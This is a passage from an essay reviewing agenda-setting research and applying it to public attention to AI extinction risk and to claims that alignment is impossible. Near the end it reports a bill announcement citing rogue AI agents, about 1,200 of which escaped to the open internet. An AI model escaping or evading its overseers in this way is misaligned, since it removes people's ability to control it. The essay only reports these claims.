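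One of those three, a survey of people involved in preventing violence in Texas schools, found that the same people worked on problems and on solutions, so the two streams were not separate. Another, a study of Canada, found that policy windows open far more often on a regular schedule, for instance after elections, than at random. Cairney and Jones describe the propositions in the third as broad and often specific to its case. By their account, then, the best of the literature did not test whether problems with solutions do better than problems without them.

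Their figures for the wider literature come from a draft of a larger review by Jones and colleagues, which appeared in the same year. Of 1,933 publications since 2000 that cited the theory, 311 applied it. Of these, 88% were qualitative, 5% quantitative and 7% mixed. Only 80 stated a research question, and 39 stated clear hypotheses.

Some of the case studies in the review count against the claim that policy change requires a solution. Cairney and Jones cite a 2008 study of China by Zhu, in which a proposal's technical infeasibility helped bring about change, which they say "almost contradicts a key aspect" of the theory. They also list several studies in which a policy passed while its solution was still vague, and officials had to find a detailed one later, sometimes at another level of government. In the German labor reforms, too, the promise of a solution was enough at first.

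They also compare Kingdon with Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who developed punctuated equilibrium theory, in which long periods of stability end in sudden change. Kingdon argues that specialists must first spend years getting used to an idea. Baumgartner and Jones argue that a burst of attention can get a radical idea adopted without that preparation, if it reaches a committee or agency less committed to existing policy. Both theories can be right about different cases, but under punctuated equilibrium advocates have less need for a familiar solution to be ready.

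Quantitative tests have been slow to appear. Herweg and Engler, in *Of barriers to entry for quantitative multiple streams applications*, attribute the delay to four difficulties: finding a method that suits the theory, specifying what causes what, turning its metaphors into falsifiable hypotheses, and measuring the variables. Researchers in the field were still calling for tests of existing hypotheses and for standard definitions in a panel proposal to the International Public Policy Association (IPPA) that followed a 2024 roundtable in Dublin.

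At least one study tests the whole theory. *Testing the Multiple Streams Framework in US State Legislatures* (DeLeo and Chow, 2024) examines how Massachusetts came to deal with adaptation to climate change. DeLeo and Chow measured attention using reports from a news service that covers the state government "gavel-to-gavel". They then estimated how each stream affected the agenda using negative binomial regression, a statistical method for count data, and traced events to look for windows and entrepreneurs.

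The study found that changes in the political stream, namely the election of a Republican governor, accounted for most of the change in the agenda. This fits the theory as a whole, since Kingdon always gave politics a large role, but it doesn't support the narrower claim about solutions and may count slightly against it. Because the study covers one subject in one state, it can show when adaptation got attention but not whether a less tractable subject would have got less.

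### The issues that nobody counted

Most of this research looks for what issues that reached the agenda had in common. Suppose a researcher finds 100 issues on a government's agenda, and 90 of them have a solution attached. Whether this is strong evidence that solutions matter depends on how many of the issues that didn't reach the agenda also had solutions, and a researcher who studies only successes has no data on those.

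Suppose the government has taken up 100 issues, 90 of them with solutions, and left 900 others off its agenda. If 810 of the issues left off have solutions, the government has taken up 10% of all issues with a solution (90 of 900) and 10% of those without one (10 of 100), so having a solution makes no difference. If only 450 have solutions, an issue with a solution is nearly eight times as likely to reach the agenda as one without. If 855 do, issues without a solution are more likely to reach it.

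| Issues off the agenda that have a solution | Issues with a solution that reach the agenda | Issues without a solution that reach the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 450 of 900 | 90 of 540 (about 17%) | 10 of 460 (about 2%) |
| 810 of 900 | 90 of 900 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| 855 of 900 | 90 of 945 (about 10%) | 10 of 55 (about 18%) |

The researcher's finding is 90 out of 100 in every row. Quite possibly, most neglected issues have solutions too, because interest groups and academics produce proposals for almost everything.

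One version of the claim can be tested using only issues that reached the agenda. Mucciaroni reads the theory as saying that an issue needs an available solution to get there. On that reading, the ten issues in the example that reached the agenda without one are enough to refute the claim. A defender would have to show that all ten had a solution after all, perhaps by pointing to old proposals, as with the German labor reforms.

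### Attention can produce the solution

Even a full count of the neglected issues would not show whether solutions attract government attention or result from it. Suppose half of the 1,000 issues in the earlier example have solutions at the start, and the government picks 100 issues without regard to this. Solutions then exist for 50 of its picks and 450 of the rest. If the government pays for research that solves 40 more of its picks, 90 of the 100 will have solutions, compared with half of the rest.

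A researcher looking at the issues at this point finds that 90 of the 100 on the agenda have solutions, as do 450 of the 900 off it. These are the numbers in the top row of the table, where having a solution seems to make an issue about eight times as likely to be on the agenda, even though solutions had no influence on what the government picked in this example. HIV treatment is a real case of the same mechanism, since governments spent heavily on research for years before effective drug combinations existed. They have done the same in other research programs launched without a known cure.

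A third factor may also produce both the attention and the solution. Well-funded, well-organized specialists can both write good proposals and get ministers' attention. Most of the studies above can't separate these explanations.

If a solution existed before officials took an interest in the problem, that interest can't have led them to fund it. Walker's count of dated technical publications and Kingdon's repeated interviews both help establish the order of events. That order still doesn't prove that the solution drew officials' attention, because advocates who expect an issue to become prominent may prepare a proposal in advance.

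Dates help less with hindsight bias. Once a law has passed, its provisions look like the solution that was available. Limits on coal dust came to be seen as the solution to black lung, the disease that miners get from breathing the dust, partly because Congress adopted them. Had Congress done nothing, a historian might have described the same limits as an expensive idea of uncertain value that the industry opposed. To avoid this bias, a researcher could give people only documents written before the decision, without telling them the outcome, and ask whether the problem had a workable solution.

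They would still have to decide whether a ban counts as a solution. If it does, hardly any dangerous technology lacks a solution, because a government can nearly always propose a ban. The theory then gives no reason to expect neglect when a technology can't be made safe. If only a technical fix counts, the coal mine law is evidence against the theory. It is most sensible to count a ban when the people involved at the time thought it could work. But that makes the theory a claim about what officials believe, and most of these studies did not measure beliefs.

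### How much the evidence supports

The claim that an issue can't reach any agenda without a solution is too strong. AIDS received a great deal of government attention before there was an effective treatment. The claim fits this case only if "solution" is broadened to include partial measures such as blood screening and public education.

It is more plausible that a clear proposal improves an issue's chances, especially of getting a decision and money. Separate studies of the US Senate, health ministries and campaign organizations all found that people there care about whether something can be done, or at least say they do. I would not put a number on the effect, because none of the studies offers a good basis for one. The evidence is weaker still for hearings and speeches. These demand little of politicians, and Kingdon himself thought a problem could attract them without a solution.

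None of this research tests what happens when an expert tells officials that a problem is unsolvable. Experiments on messages that convey hopelessness come closer, because the researcher decides who hears which message. A good study of agendas would start from a list of problems drawn up for another purpose, such as a ranking of diseases by the number of deaths they cause. It would record what officials believed about the remedies in the first year, then follow every problem on the list for a decade, including those that never got a hearing.

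## Does attention fade once the cost of solving a problem is known?

Kingdon was mainly interested in officials. The American economist Anthony Downs wrote about the public, and thought that people lose interest in a problem once they find out what solving it would take. In his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, which Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length, he argued that public interest in a domestic problem tends to rise suddenly, last a short time and fade while the problem is still largely unsolved. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

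1. The pre-problem stage. Some experts or interest groups may be alarmed about a bad condition, but most people aren't paying attention to it.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. People suddenly notice the problem, perhaps after dramatic events such as the American city riots of 1965 to 1967, and feel sure that society can fix it fairly soon.
3. Realizing the cost of significant progress. People gradually learn that a solution would take a great deal of money and major sacrifices by large groups.
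4. Gradual decline of intense public interest. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about the subject, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually on the rise.
5. The post-problem stage. Interest is low, with occasional revivals, but programs that the government set up earlier usually survive.

In Downs's account, interest starts to fall when people realize the cost of solving the problem. They learn that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit some people, often millions. Smog, for example, comes largely from cars, and people who dislike smog still want to drive.

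Downs thought that public alarm in the second stage always comes with confidence about solving the problem, partly because American voters press politicians to claim that every problem can be solved. Experts who call a problem unsolvable from the start raise alarm without that confidence. Downs gave no example of an issue that began this way, so it isn't clear from his theory whether such an issue would ever become prominent.

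### "Too expensive" and "impossible"

Downs wrote mainly about solutions that cost too much. Unlike a solution that doesn't exist, an expensive one can become cheaper or be bought in part. In 1972 it was reasonable to think that Americans would have to drive less to have cleaner air, but from 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters, which remove much of the pollution from exhaust, and people kept driving. A government can also pay for part of a solution, such as cleaning up the worst rivers first.

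The reactions Downs described would probably differ too. People who think a problem is unsolvable may well be discouraged, but nobody is asking them to make sacrifices for a solution, so they have none to resent.

For a dangerous technology, however, the two messages are connected. If nobody can make the technology safe, the remaining remedy is to do without it, which may be very expensive. Someone who hears that alignment is impossible could lose interest because the problem seems hopeless, or could accept that a ban would work but object to its cost. A poll that measures only interest can't distinguish these reactions.

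Downs expected concern about the environment to last longer than most, partly because new technology could solve much of the problem without people having to change how they lived. He also pointed out that pollution is visible and threatens nearly everyone, that the public could blame a few wealthy companies, and that businesses could pass the cost on through prices, which voters notice less than taxes. Still, he warned against underestimating how easily the public gets bored.

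His forecast was about half right. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern*, a review of a decade of polls, found that people had largely stopped naming pollution when pollsters asked about the biggest problems, but that support for protecting the environment had lasted. Its later article, *Public opinion on the environment*, describes the same combination in the 1990s, when large majorities were committed to a healthy environment but most people were paying attention to other things.

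The cost of cleaning up may have contributed to the fall in attention. The 1973 oil crisis and the recession that followed may also have contributed, by giving people other things to worry about.

### What a wave of attention leaves behind

Downs based the cycle on his own observations and did not measure anything. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it using changes in the organization of the US federal government. Peters and Hogwood coded 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982 in which the government created, replaced or abolished an organization, and sorted the events by policy area and decade.

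Almost every area had at least one clear peak. The environment was the most concentrated, with 67% of its events in the 1970s, and natural resources the least, with 29% in its busiest decade. The peaks came at different times, which fits Downs's idea that issues replace one another as the focus of attention.

Peters and Hogwood also compared these peaks with answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country. Reorganization peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of twelve areas, a decade later in four, and earlier only in social welfare.

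Downs claimed that a problem gets more attention after its period of prominence than it did before. Peters and Hogwood agreed, reporting that activity in five areas was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. This figure probably overstates the effect, because their "1930s" begin in March 1933 and their "1970s" run to the middle of 1982. Converted to yearly rates, their counts show a fall in transportation, from about 2.2 events a year before its 1960s peak to about 1.8 after it. The rate for welfare, which peaked in the same decade, roughly doubled.

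They also noticed that Downs did not specify whether people learn the cost before or after the government acts. If they learn it afterwards, there is already an agency with a staff and a budget, and it won't close just because the public is disappointed. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up in the 1960s to fight poverty. Congress replaced it in 1975 and the successor closed in 1981, but Head Start, a preschool program that the office launched, still exists.

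An early warning that a problem is unsolvable could therefore harm a cause more than the same warning ten years later, because no institution would exist yet to keep the work going. Peters and Hogwood's data can't be used to test this, since they counted events by decade and had no measure of when people learned what a solution would cost.

Baumgartner and Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), traced the long stable periods in their theory partly to these leftover institutions. A wave of enthusiasm creates agencies that make policy for decades with little public attention, until a wave of criticism ends the arrangement. After the Second World War, optimism about nuclear power produced the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry. Critics began to attract attention in the late 1960s, and Congress voted to abolish the commission in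 1974. That second wave had little of the euphoria that Downs described. So fear may be enough to end an existing arrangement, even if people need some hope to build a new one.

### Boredom, cost or competition

An issue can also fade without anyone learning its cost. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that problems compete for space in public arenas such as newspapers, courts and legislative committees. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity. A front page has room for only a few stories, and a committee has time for only so many hearings. The number of prominent problems depends on this capacity rather than on how many harmful conditions exist. A problem loses its place when a more dramatic one arrives or when audiences have heard the same story too often.

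Downs mentioned both boredom and rival issues, so the two accounts overlap. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know what people were hearing just before interest fell. Katherine McComas and James Shanahan came close to measuring this in *Telling Stories About Global Climate Change* (1999), a study of the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1980 to 1995. Articles emphasized the dangers of warming while coverage was rising, and gave more space to the economics of dealing with it once coverage had leveled off or begun to fall. This is the order Downs predicted. But journalists may write about costs because the dangers are no longer news, in which case the cost stories result from declining interest.

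Other research suggests that attention to an issue can rise and fall more than once. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist, wrote in 1995 that she had watched the media go through two full cycles on the environment, each time exaggerating the danger, turning to doubters and then dropping the subject. Monika Djerf-Pierre found repeated waves of environmental coverage in fifty years of Swedish television news, and in related work found that news about the economy and war tended to displace it. If attention comes in waves, a fall may be temporary, and it is hard to attribute the fall to a cost that people had already learned about the first time.

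### Attention to AI risk since 2023

Downs thought problems that go through the cycle tend to have three features: most people suffer from them much less than a minority does, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problems are not exciting, or no longer are.

The risk from superintelligence partly fits this pattern. Nobody has yet suffered from a superintelligence, so people have even less direct experience of the problem than most have of poverty. Many people also benefit from the technology behind it. *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (Axios, 2025) reports that nearly seven in ten Americans surveyed had used AI. But AI is hardly dull, and each new model or accident can restart media coverage.

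Internet searches show the rise and fall of attention most clearly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) uses Google data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. That November, a summit of governments on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England had little effect on these searches.

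The searches rose again in August 2025, but this smaller peak came during a much larger surge in searches for "AI suicide", after news coverage of the death of a 16-year-old in California. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero, rose at the same time. Downs expected something similar in his post-problem stage, when part of an old issue can become attached to a new one. However, Google's data show only relative interest, and we can't tell from a search whether the person was worried.

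Polls show a different pattern. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes five surveys that asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The Observatory counted people as aware if they mentioned AI unprompted. The other series in the table cover AI more generally. The figures on excitement and concern come from the Pew Research Center, as quoted in New Space Economy's *What Do Americans Think About Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), and those on job fears come from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

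| What the pollsters measured in the US | Results |
|---|---|
| Name AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025, 34% in 2026 |
| More concerned than excited about the growing use of AI (New Space Economy) | 37% in 2021, 50% in 2025 |
| Employed, and very or somewhat concerned that AI may make their job obsolete (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025, 30% in March 2026 |
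| Concerned about AI (Axios) | 30% in 2024, 33% in 2025 |

The Observatory's series is the only one here about extinction, and it rises throughout. Its surveys had just 300 respondents, all from an online panel, and the Observatory calls the method rough. With samples that small, the increase from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the increase from 24% to 34% probably isn't. The first survey came before the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the December 2025 survey came two months after a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The Observatory ran no surveys in the 20 months before the December 2025 one, so a temporary fall in 2024 or early 2025 would not appear.

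In Pew's surveys, concern rose quickly around the time ChatGPT became popular, had reached 52% by 2023, and then stayed level. Giving only the first and last figures makes this look like a steady climb. The three-point dip in job fears between 2023 and 2025 may be just sampling error.

Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings also rose, by 21.3% across 75 countries from 2023 to 2024, according to Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025. As with mentions of AI in the US Congress, though, the total reveals little about how much attention safety got.

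Downs's theory is about which problems people prioritize, and people can worry about a problem without prioritizing it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in late May and early June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Of those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten left AI out of their top two.

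People rank AI higher when asked about the future. In a 15-country poll that GZERO Media (2026) reported in June, just over a third of people put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration.

### The reported fall from 67% to 36%

Some people who want stronger AI safety rules have cited a much more dramatic trend. They say a survey of more than 10,000 people by the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that works on public opinion about AI, found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. If that were true, it would be the best evidence that the public was in Downs's fourth stage.

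The Seismic Foundation carried out the survey once, in June 2025, so the survey can't have shown such a fall by itself. The press release for the foundation's report on the survey, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), doesn't mention one either. The 67% in the press release is the share of parents who would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI.

In November 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, wrote that concern about loss of control was steady at around 60%, citing the foundation's report among other sources. They added that some other polls suggest concern about AI harms has declined, so the figures may come from comparing two surveys.

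Such comparisons are risky because small changes in which answers count as concern can change the result a lot. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85% of Americans were concerned in the summer of 2025. Counting only those who were "very" or "extremely" concerned gives 58%, and counting only those who were "extremely" concerned gives 31%. A pollster who changed which answers to count could therefore report a fall as large as the one people attribute to Seismic, even if opinion had not changed.

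The supposed fall should not be used as evidence until someone identifies two surveys that used the same question. It also makes little sense to ask whether events in autumn 2026 reversed it. None of the polls above is recent enough to show opinion that autumn, though awareness of extinction risk already appeared to be rising in the Observatory's figures. The Observatory thinks faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue AI systems may explain the latest increase.

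### Has the public reached the cost stage?

That leaves the drop in searches after May 2023 as the only clear fall in attention, and it doesn't look like a reaction to cost. No government was proposing to halt AI development in the following months, so the public had no such cost to consider. There is also no sign that people had concluded that alignment was impossible. A statement made the news and then dropped out of it, as Hilgartner and Bosk would expect.

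For most of the public, the cost stage may not have begun. People can say they fear AI without giving anything up, and they will learn what a ban would take from them only if a government seriously proposes one. The amount they would lose is probably growing. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more even as their views of it worsened. Drivers in 1972 similarly disliked smog but kept buying cars. A ban limited to superintelligence would take less from people, since they could keep the AI tools they already use.

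## How does a problem stop looking like fate?

People can know about a danger for years without expecting anyone to do anything about it, because they think of it as bad luck. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that a difficulty enters politics when people stop seeing it as an accident and start seeing it as something humans control. A causal story, the subject of her article, is an account of who or what caused a harm, and it implies who should act.

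Wildavsky counted something as a problem if people could do something about it, whereas Stone asks whether people caused it. The answers can differ, since building codes help even against earthquakes that nobody caused.

### Four kinds of cause

Stone sorted causal stories by whether someone guided the action and intended the consequences, treating these as two separate questions. *Individual Interpretation Matters* (Adams, 2012) reproduces the resulting table. Most of the examples below come from a textbook chapter, *Developing Causal Stories*.

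| | Intended consequences | Unintended consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Purposeful action** | Intentional cause: cigarette makers kept selling after they received evidence that cigarettes are harmful | Inadvertent cause: a US law meant to raise basic school skills led to less money for gifted pupils |
| **Unguided action** | Mechanical cause: a machine works as its designers planned and hurts people | Accidental cause: a hurricane destroys a town |

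A cause is intentional when people act knowing that harm will follow, even if they don't want that harm. Cigarette makers, for example, wanted to sell cigarettes, not to kill smokers. A cause is mechanical when somebody wants a result but leaves the action to a machine, or to an official who applies a rule to the letter.

People often argue about which category an event belongs in. In January 2018, Hawaii sent residents a false warning of a ballistic missile. Human error caused the alert, but officials attributed the delay in correcting it to a flaw in the alert system, which moved part of the blame from a person to a machine.

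Stone thought that accident and intention are the strong positions in such arguments. Calling a problem an accident is the best defense, because then nobody is responsible, and calling it intentional is the best attack. Someone who argues that the cause was mechanical or inadvertent has to admit that people were involved but deny that they were fully responsible. Research on blame fits this ranking. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) explain that people must decide that an agent caused an outcome before they can blame anyone for it.

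Stone's textbook *Policy Paradox* also discusses complex causes, where a harm comes from how a large system works, the habits of institutions, or a long history. Stone thought these explanations were often accurate but of little use in politics, because they identify nobody who could take responsibility and no obvious place to intervene.

In road safety research, for example, *Do not blame the driver* (2015) traced the contributing factors in 27 investigations of highway crashes and mapped how they were related. It concluded that this way of thinking had not meaningfully reached policy, although many people had advocated it.

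*Raising complex public health challenges on local government agendas*, a Norwegian case study, found something different about young people who are not in education, work or training. Describing them as a problem for the whole system, rather than as individuals with problems, helped put the subject on a local government's agenda. But the description also presented the subject as a shortage of workers, which gave local businesses a reason to get involved. Perhaps a complex description works when it still gives particular people something to do.

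### What people do with a causal story

People use causal stories to say who is responsible, who should fix the harm and which remedy is fair. If drivers crash because they are careless, the police and driving schools should deal with the problem. If manufacturers knowingly sell dangerous cars, legislators can reasonably regulate them, and courts can punish them.

Blaming a problem on fate relieves everyone of responsibility for it. If a prisoner's suicide was inevitable, for example, the prison has nothing to change. *‘Unforeseeable’ and ‘inevitable’* examines how reports from Scotland's official inquiries into deaths in prison explain suicides. The reports emphasize the prisoner's mental illness, past life or drug use, and rarely if ever attribute a death to the prison's environment or ways of working.

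Still, Stone's claim is too strong if it means that accidents stay out of politics. Governments spend a great deal on relief after hurricanes. According to *Measles, Media and Memory*, a study of newspaper coverage, journalists in the first years after the measles vaccine was introduced treated the disease as an accident of nature that people could now avoid. That story suited a vaccination campaign. So describing a problem as an accident may discourage punishment and prohibition more than other kinds of action, provided people believe some protection exists.

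### Car deaths and pesticide deaths

For decades, American safety campaigns blamed car deaths mainly on bad drivers. From the 1940s onwards, some engineers and physicians drew attention to what they later called the second collision, in which the driver's body hits the steering column or the dashboard. A careless driver may have caused the first collision, but the manufacturer chose how hard the dashboard would be. The engineers and physicians therefore didn't have to show that drivers were careful, because they were pointing to another cause of the deaths, one that a few companies controlled. In 1966 Congress began to regulate car design.

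A problem can also start to look like fate. Greenwood (2023) studied British road safety policy from 1987 to 2021 using 35 interviews, parliamentary debates and policy documents. Before 2002, officials accepted road deaths as a policy problem and adopted new measures. After about 2003, people in the debate presented the deaths as accidental and therefore unavoidable, and progress slowed. The government also dropped its targets and had less money from 2011, so the change in framing can't be the whole explanation.

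Sri Lanka is a clearer case, because suicide seemed beyond any regulator's reach. In 1995 the country had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, and many people died by swallowing pesticides. *Policymaking ‘under the radar’* describes how officials at first saw self-poisoning as a social problem that did not concern agricultural policymakers. Doctors treating the victims then began working with the office that registers pesticides. By the time a presidential committee on suicide met, the link with pesticides was well established, and four of the six points in the resulting plan directly concerned pesticides.

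Sri Lanka restricted the most toxic pesticides in 1995 and 1998. The epidemiologist David Gunnell and colleagues reported in 2007 that the suicide rate had halved by 2005, and that changes in unemployment, alcohol misuse and the civil war did not seem to explain the fall. Officials had found a cause they could control, even though nobody had found a cure for despair. They did not need to blame anyone, since the pesticides were working as their makers intended. Stone ranked mechanical stories as weak, but this one was enough for a regulator who already had the power to act and did not need to win a public argument.

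### Does blame change what people support?

Case studies can't separate a story's effect from the effects of everything else that changed at the time. Adams tested part of Stone's ranking in an experiment about whether to return wild bison to public grassland in Montana. Each of the 778 students read a neutral text or one of four stories. Two stories favored the bison and two opposed them, and each pair had one version with intentional harm and one with inadvertent harm. The students answered the same six opinion questions before and after reading.

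Adams divided the readers of each story by whether they had supported the plan, opposed it or been neutral, which gave six groups for each kind of cause. Stories with an intentional cause produced a statistically significant change in opinion in five of the six groups, and stories with an inadvertent cause did so in two of six.

The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest. Adams used one-tailed tests, which detect change only in the expected direction and are easier to pass. By the usual two-tailed standard, her figures show a significant change in three of six groups for intentional stories and in none for inadvertent ones. She tested each kind of story against the neutral text, but not the two kinds against each other. The changes were also small. An intentional story, together with the students' knowledge, ideology and earlier preference, accounted for only about 6% of the variation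 in how far opinions moved. She did not test an accidental story, so the experiment can't show what happens when people stop attributing a harm to fate.

A larger experiment suggests that people can change their minds about blame without changing their priorities. In *Participatory Research to Build Narrative Power*, Murad, Medero and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,587 US adults to read one of three stories about health care or no story. One praised the American system and stressed personal responsibility. The other two, written with community organizers, named an antagonist and described care as either unaffordable or needlessly complicated.

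Readers of the personal responsibility story blamed patients more (2.48 on a scale from 1 to 5) than readers of the unaffordability story (2.05) or the complexity story (2.13). But the groups did not differ significantly in how important they considered government action. Ratings averaged 4.45 out of 5, so they had little room to rise. Readers of the complexity story were somewhat more willing to join a rally than people who read nothing, by 0.23 points on a five-point scale.

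Policy doesn't always follow the story either. In the measles coverage, journalists moved from accidental causes to inadvertent ones, such as parents who did not understand the value of vaccination, and then to people who deliberately spread misinformation. Stone associated intentional stories with conservatives and inadvertent ones with liberals. The stories became more conservative in this sense, but American vaccination policy became more liberal as the federal government took a larger role in providing vaccines.

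Together, these studies support a modest version of Stone's argument. Causal stories can change whom people blame, and saying that someone caused a problem on purpose may be slightly more persuasive than saying they caused it by mistake. Whether this puts a subject on the decision agenda depends on many other factors.

### Sorting the stories about AI

Stone was not writing about AI, but most stories about its dangers fit one of her types. Some could fit more than one.

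| Story about AI | Type of cause | Who could act, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is inevitable | Accidental | Nobody can stop it, but governments can prepare for the effects |
| Companies and countries are in a race that none of them controls | Complex | No single competitor can end the race, but they might agree to stop together |
| AI systems are "grown, not built" | Inadvertent | Developers can do more research and testing |
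| An AI system does what its training rewarded, with harmful results | Mechanical | Developers can change what they reward |
| Companies knowingly build what they cannot control | Intentional | Governments can forbid it and punish those responsible |

"Grown, not built" refers to how developers make these systems. They run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than programming each behavior, and nobody can tell from those numbers everything the system will do. This causal story is a good excuse the first time something goes wrong, but a worse one after years of warnings. A developer who knows that training produces unwanted behavior and carries on is at least reckless, and the same fact about the technology can then support an accusation of intent.

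The sponsors of a 2026 US bill to ban superintelligence made that accusation. TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders as saying that the leaders of the major AI companies publicly acknowledge that they don't fully understand the technology and that "it is escaping their control". It also quotes his objection to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", and Representative Greg Casar's description of advanced AI as "less regulated than the average food truck". Sanders held the company leaders responsible, and Casar pointed to the government's failure to regulate them. The bill's prison terms also fit a story in which people act knowingly.

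Their announcement also cited AI agents that had gone rogue, including about 1,200 that escaped to the open internet. The word "rogue" suggests a machine that chose to misbehave, whereas the machine in Stone's mechanical cause has no will of its own. If people need an agent to blame, some may blame the AI instead of the company that trained it. Sanders kept attention on the humans by quoting the companies' own admissions.

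### "Alignment is impossible" as fate and as a choice

The claim that alignment is impossible doesn't by itself give people anyone to blame, because nobody is responsible for a limit on what people can do with machines. Its political implications depend on whether somebody is bound to build superintelligence, which speakers often don't address.

Suppose a minister hears that superintelligence is coming and that nobody will be able to control it. This is a story about fate, and it is bleaker than one about a hurricane because the government can't evacuate anyone or rebuild afterwards. Stone's theory predicts that the minister will turn to other problems. Now suppose the minister hears that a few named companies are trying to build a superintelligence even though nobody could control it. The technical claim is the same, but the danger now comes from something the government could forbid, so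 the theory predicts pressure for a ban.

In the second version, the impossibility of alignment strengthens the case against the companies building AI. A company could reply that it employs many people to work on alignment if the problem were only difficult, but that work is no excuse for going ahead if the problem can't be solved.

The companies have two good replies. One is that they don't accept the impossibility claim. A developer who sincerely believes that alignment is achievable is not knowingly building something uncontrollable, even if the belief is wrong, so the story becomes one of inadvertence. This may be why company leaders' admissions of how little they understand are more useful to campaigners than impossibility theorems. Campaigners who quote these admissions can accuse the leaders of recklessness without proving that alignment is impossible.

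The other reply is that if one company stops, a competitor will build superintelligence instead. Someone who says this can fully accept the danger and still deny that any one company or country has a real choice. Blaming American executives will not persuade a legislator who expects a Chinese laboratory to build superintelligence anyway.

None of these experiments concerned AI, so the two opposite predictions are inferences from Stone's theory. To test them, a researcher could give all participants the same statement that alignment is impossible, then tell half of them that superintelligence is inevitable and the other half that named companies are choosing to build it. The researcher would then ask how much priority the subject deserves and whether they would support a ban. A poll that asked only whether alignment is possible would not reveal this difference, because two people who both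 answer no may disagree about whether anyone has to build superintelligence.

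## How is "nothing can be done" used to keep an issue off the agenda?

When a company says that a competitor will build superintelligence anyway, it is claiming that no rule would change the outcome. That may be true, but the claim also suits anyone who doesn't want a rule. Since the 1960s, political scientists have studied how people with something to lose keep subjects away from decision makers. Their work suggests that when a government seems to ignore a problem because it has no solution, someone may in fact have kept officials from discussing the solution.

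### Gary and East Chicago

In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz used the term "nondecision-making" for limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. For example, it is a nondecision when nobody proposes a smoke rule because everyone can guess how the town's leaders would react, whereas a council that debates the rule and votes it down has made a decision. Bachrach and Baratz took an example from a study of a small American town where school administrators kept quiet about their grievances. Rural values were dominant in the town, it settled everything by unanimous vote, and few of its leaders were professionals.

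Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept of nondecisions doesn't separate covert control by particular people from a general bias in how a community works. A decision that never happened is also hard to study, a problem the political scientist Matthew Crenson dealt with by comparing cities.

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Crenson asked why some American cities took up air pollution later or less effectively than others. According to Lukes's *Power* (2021), Crenson first showed that neither pollution levels nor the cities' social characteristics fully explained the differences. He then studied two neighboring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962.

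U.S. Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, while East Chicago had several steel companies. Gary also had a strong party organization, which East Chicago lacked when it acted. Crenson found that U.S. Steel rarely had to intervene, because for a long time its reputation kept anyone from raising the issue. When activists did raise it, executives agreed that the pollution was terrible and then took no position. One activist later wished there had been a fight, because then something might have come of it.

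Crenson tested these explanations with interviews of political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution got less political attention where industry had a reputation for power and where industry stayed silent about dirty air. A strong party organization usually reduced attention too, since clean air benefits everyone a little and gives a party machine no favors to hand out. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party increased attention, because the party wanted influence with industry. Cities also tended to ignore dirty air when business development was a local concern.

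Gary fits poorly with the theory that problems stay off the agenda because they lack solutions. A neighboring city had adopted a policy solution 13 years earlier, so Gary's officials could hardly have thought that none existed.

This evidence is limited because the two cities differed in more than one relevant way, and the interviews can show a pattern but not its cause. Gary's residents may also have had their own reasons for silence. Lukes thinks people would obviously rather not be poisoned, assuming that cleaner air would not put them out of work. Capella (2016), in *Agenda-setting policy*, reports that the city feared U.S. Steel would move elsewhere. If residents chose jobs over cleaner air, an outsider would struggle to tell that choice from a silence the company had imposed.

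### From avoidance to threats

Agenda denial is what opponents do to keep officials from considering an issue at all. The political scientists Roger Cobb and Marc Ross edited the first book on the subject, *Cultural Strategies of Agenda Denial* (1997). They assumed that opponents start with the strategy that takes the fewest resources and move to more demanding ones if it fails. The table follows Capella's summary of these strategies and adds some examples.

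| Strategy and cost | What opponents do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance (low) | Ignore the issue, deny that it is a problem, or question the standing of the people raising it | After a flood, officials blame an exceptional combination of events |
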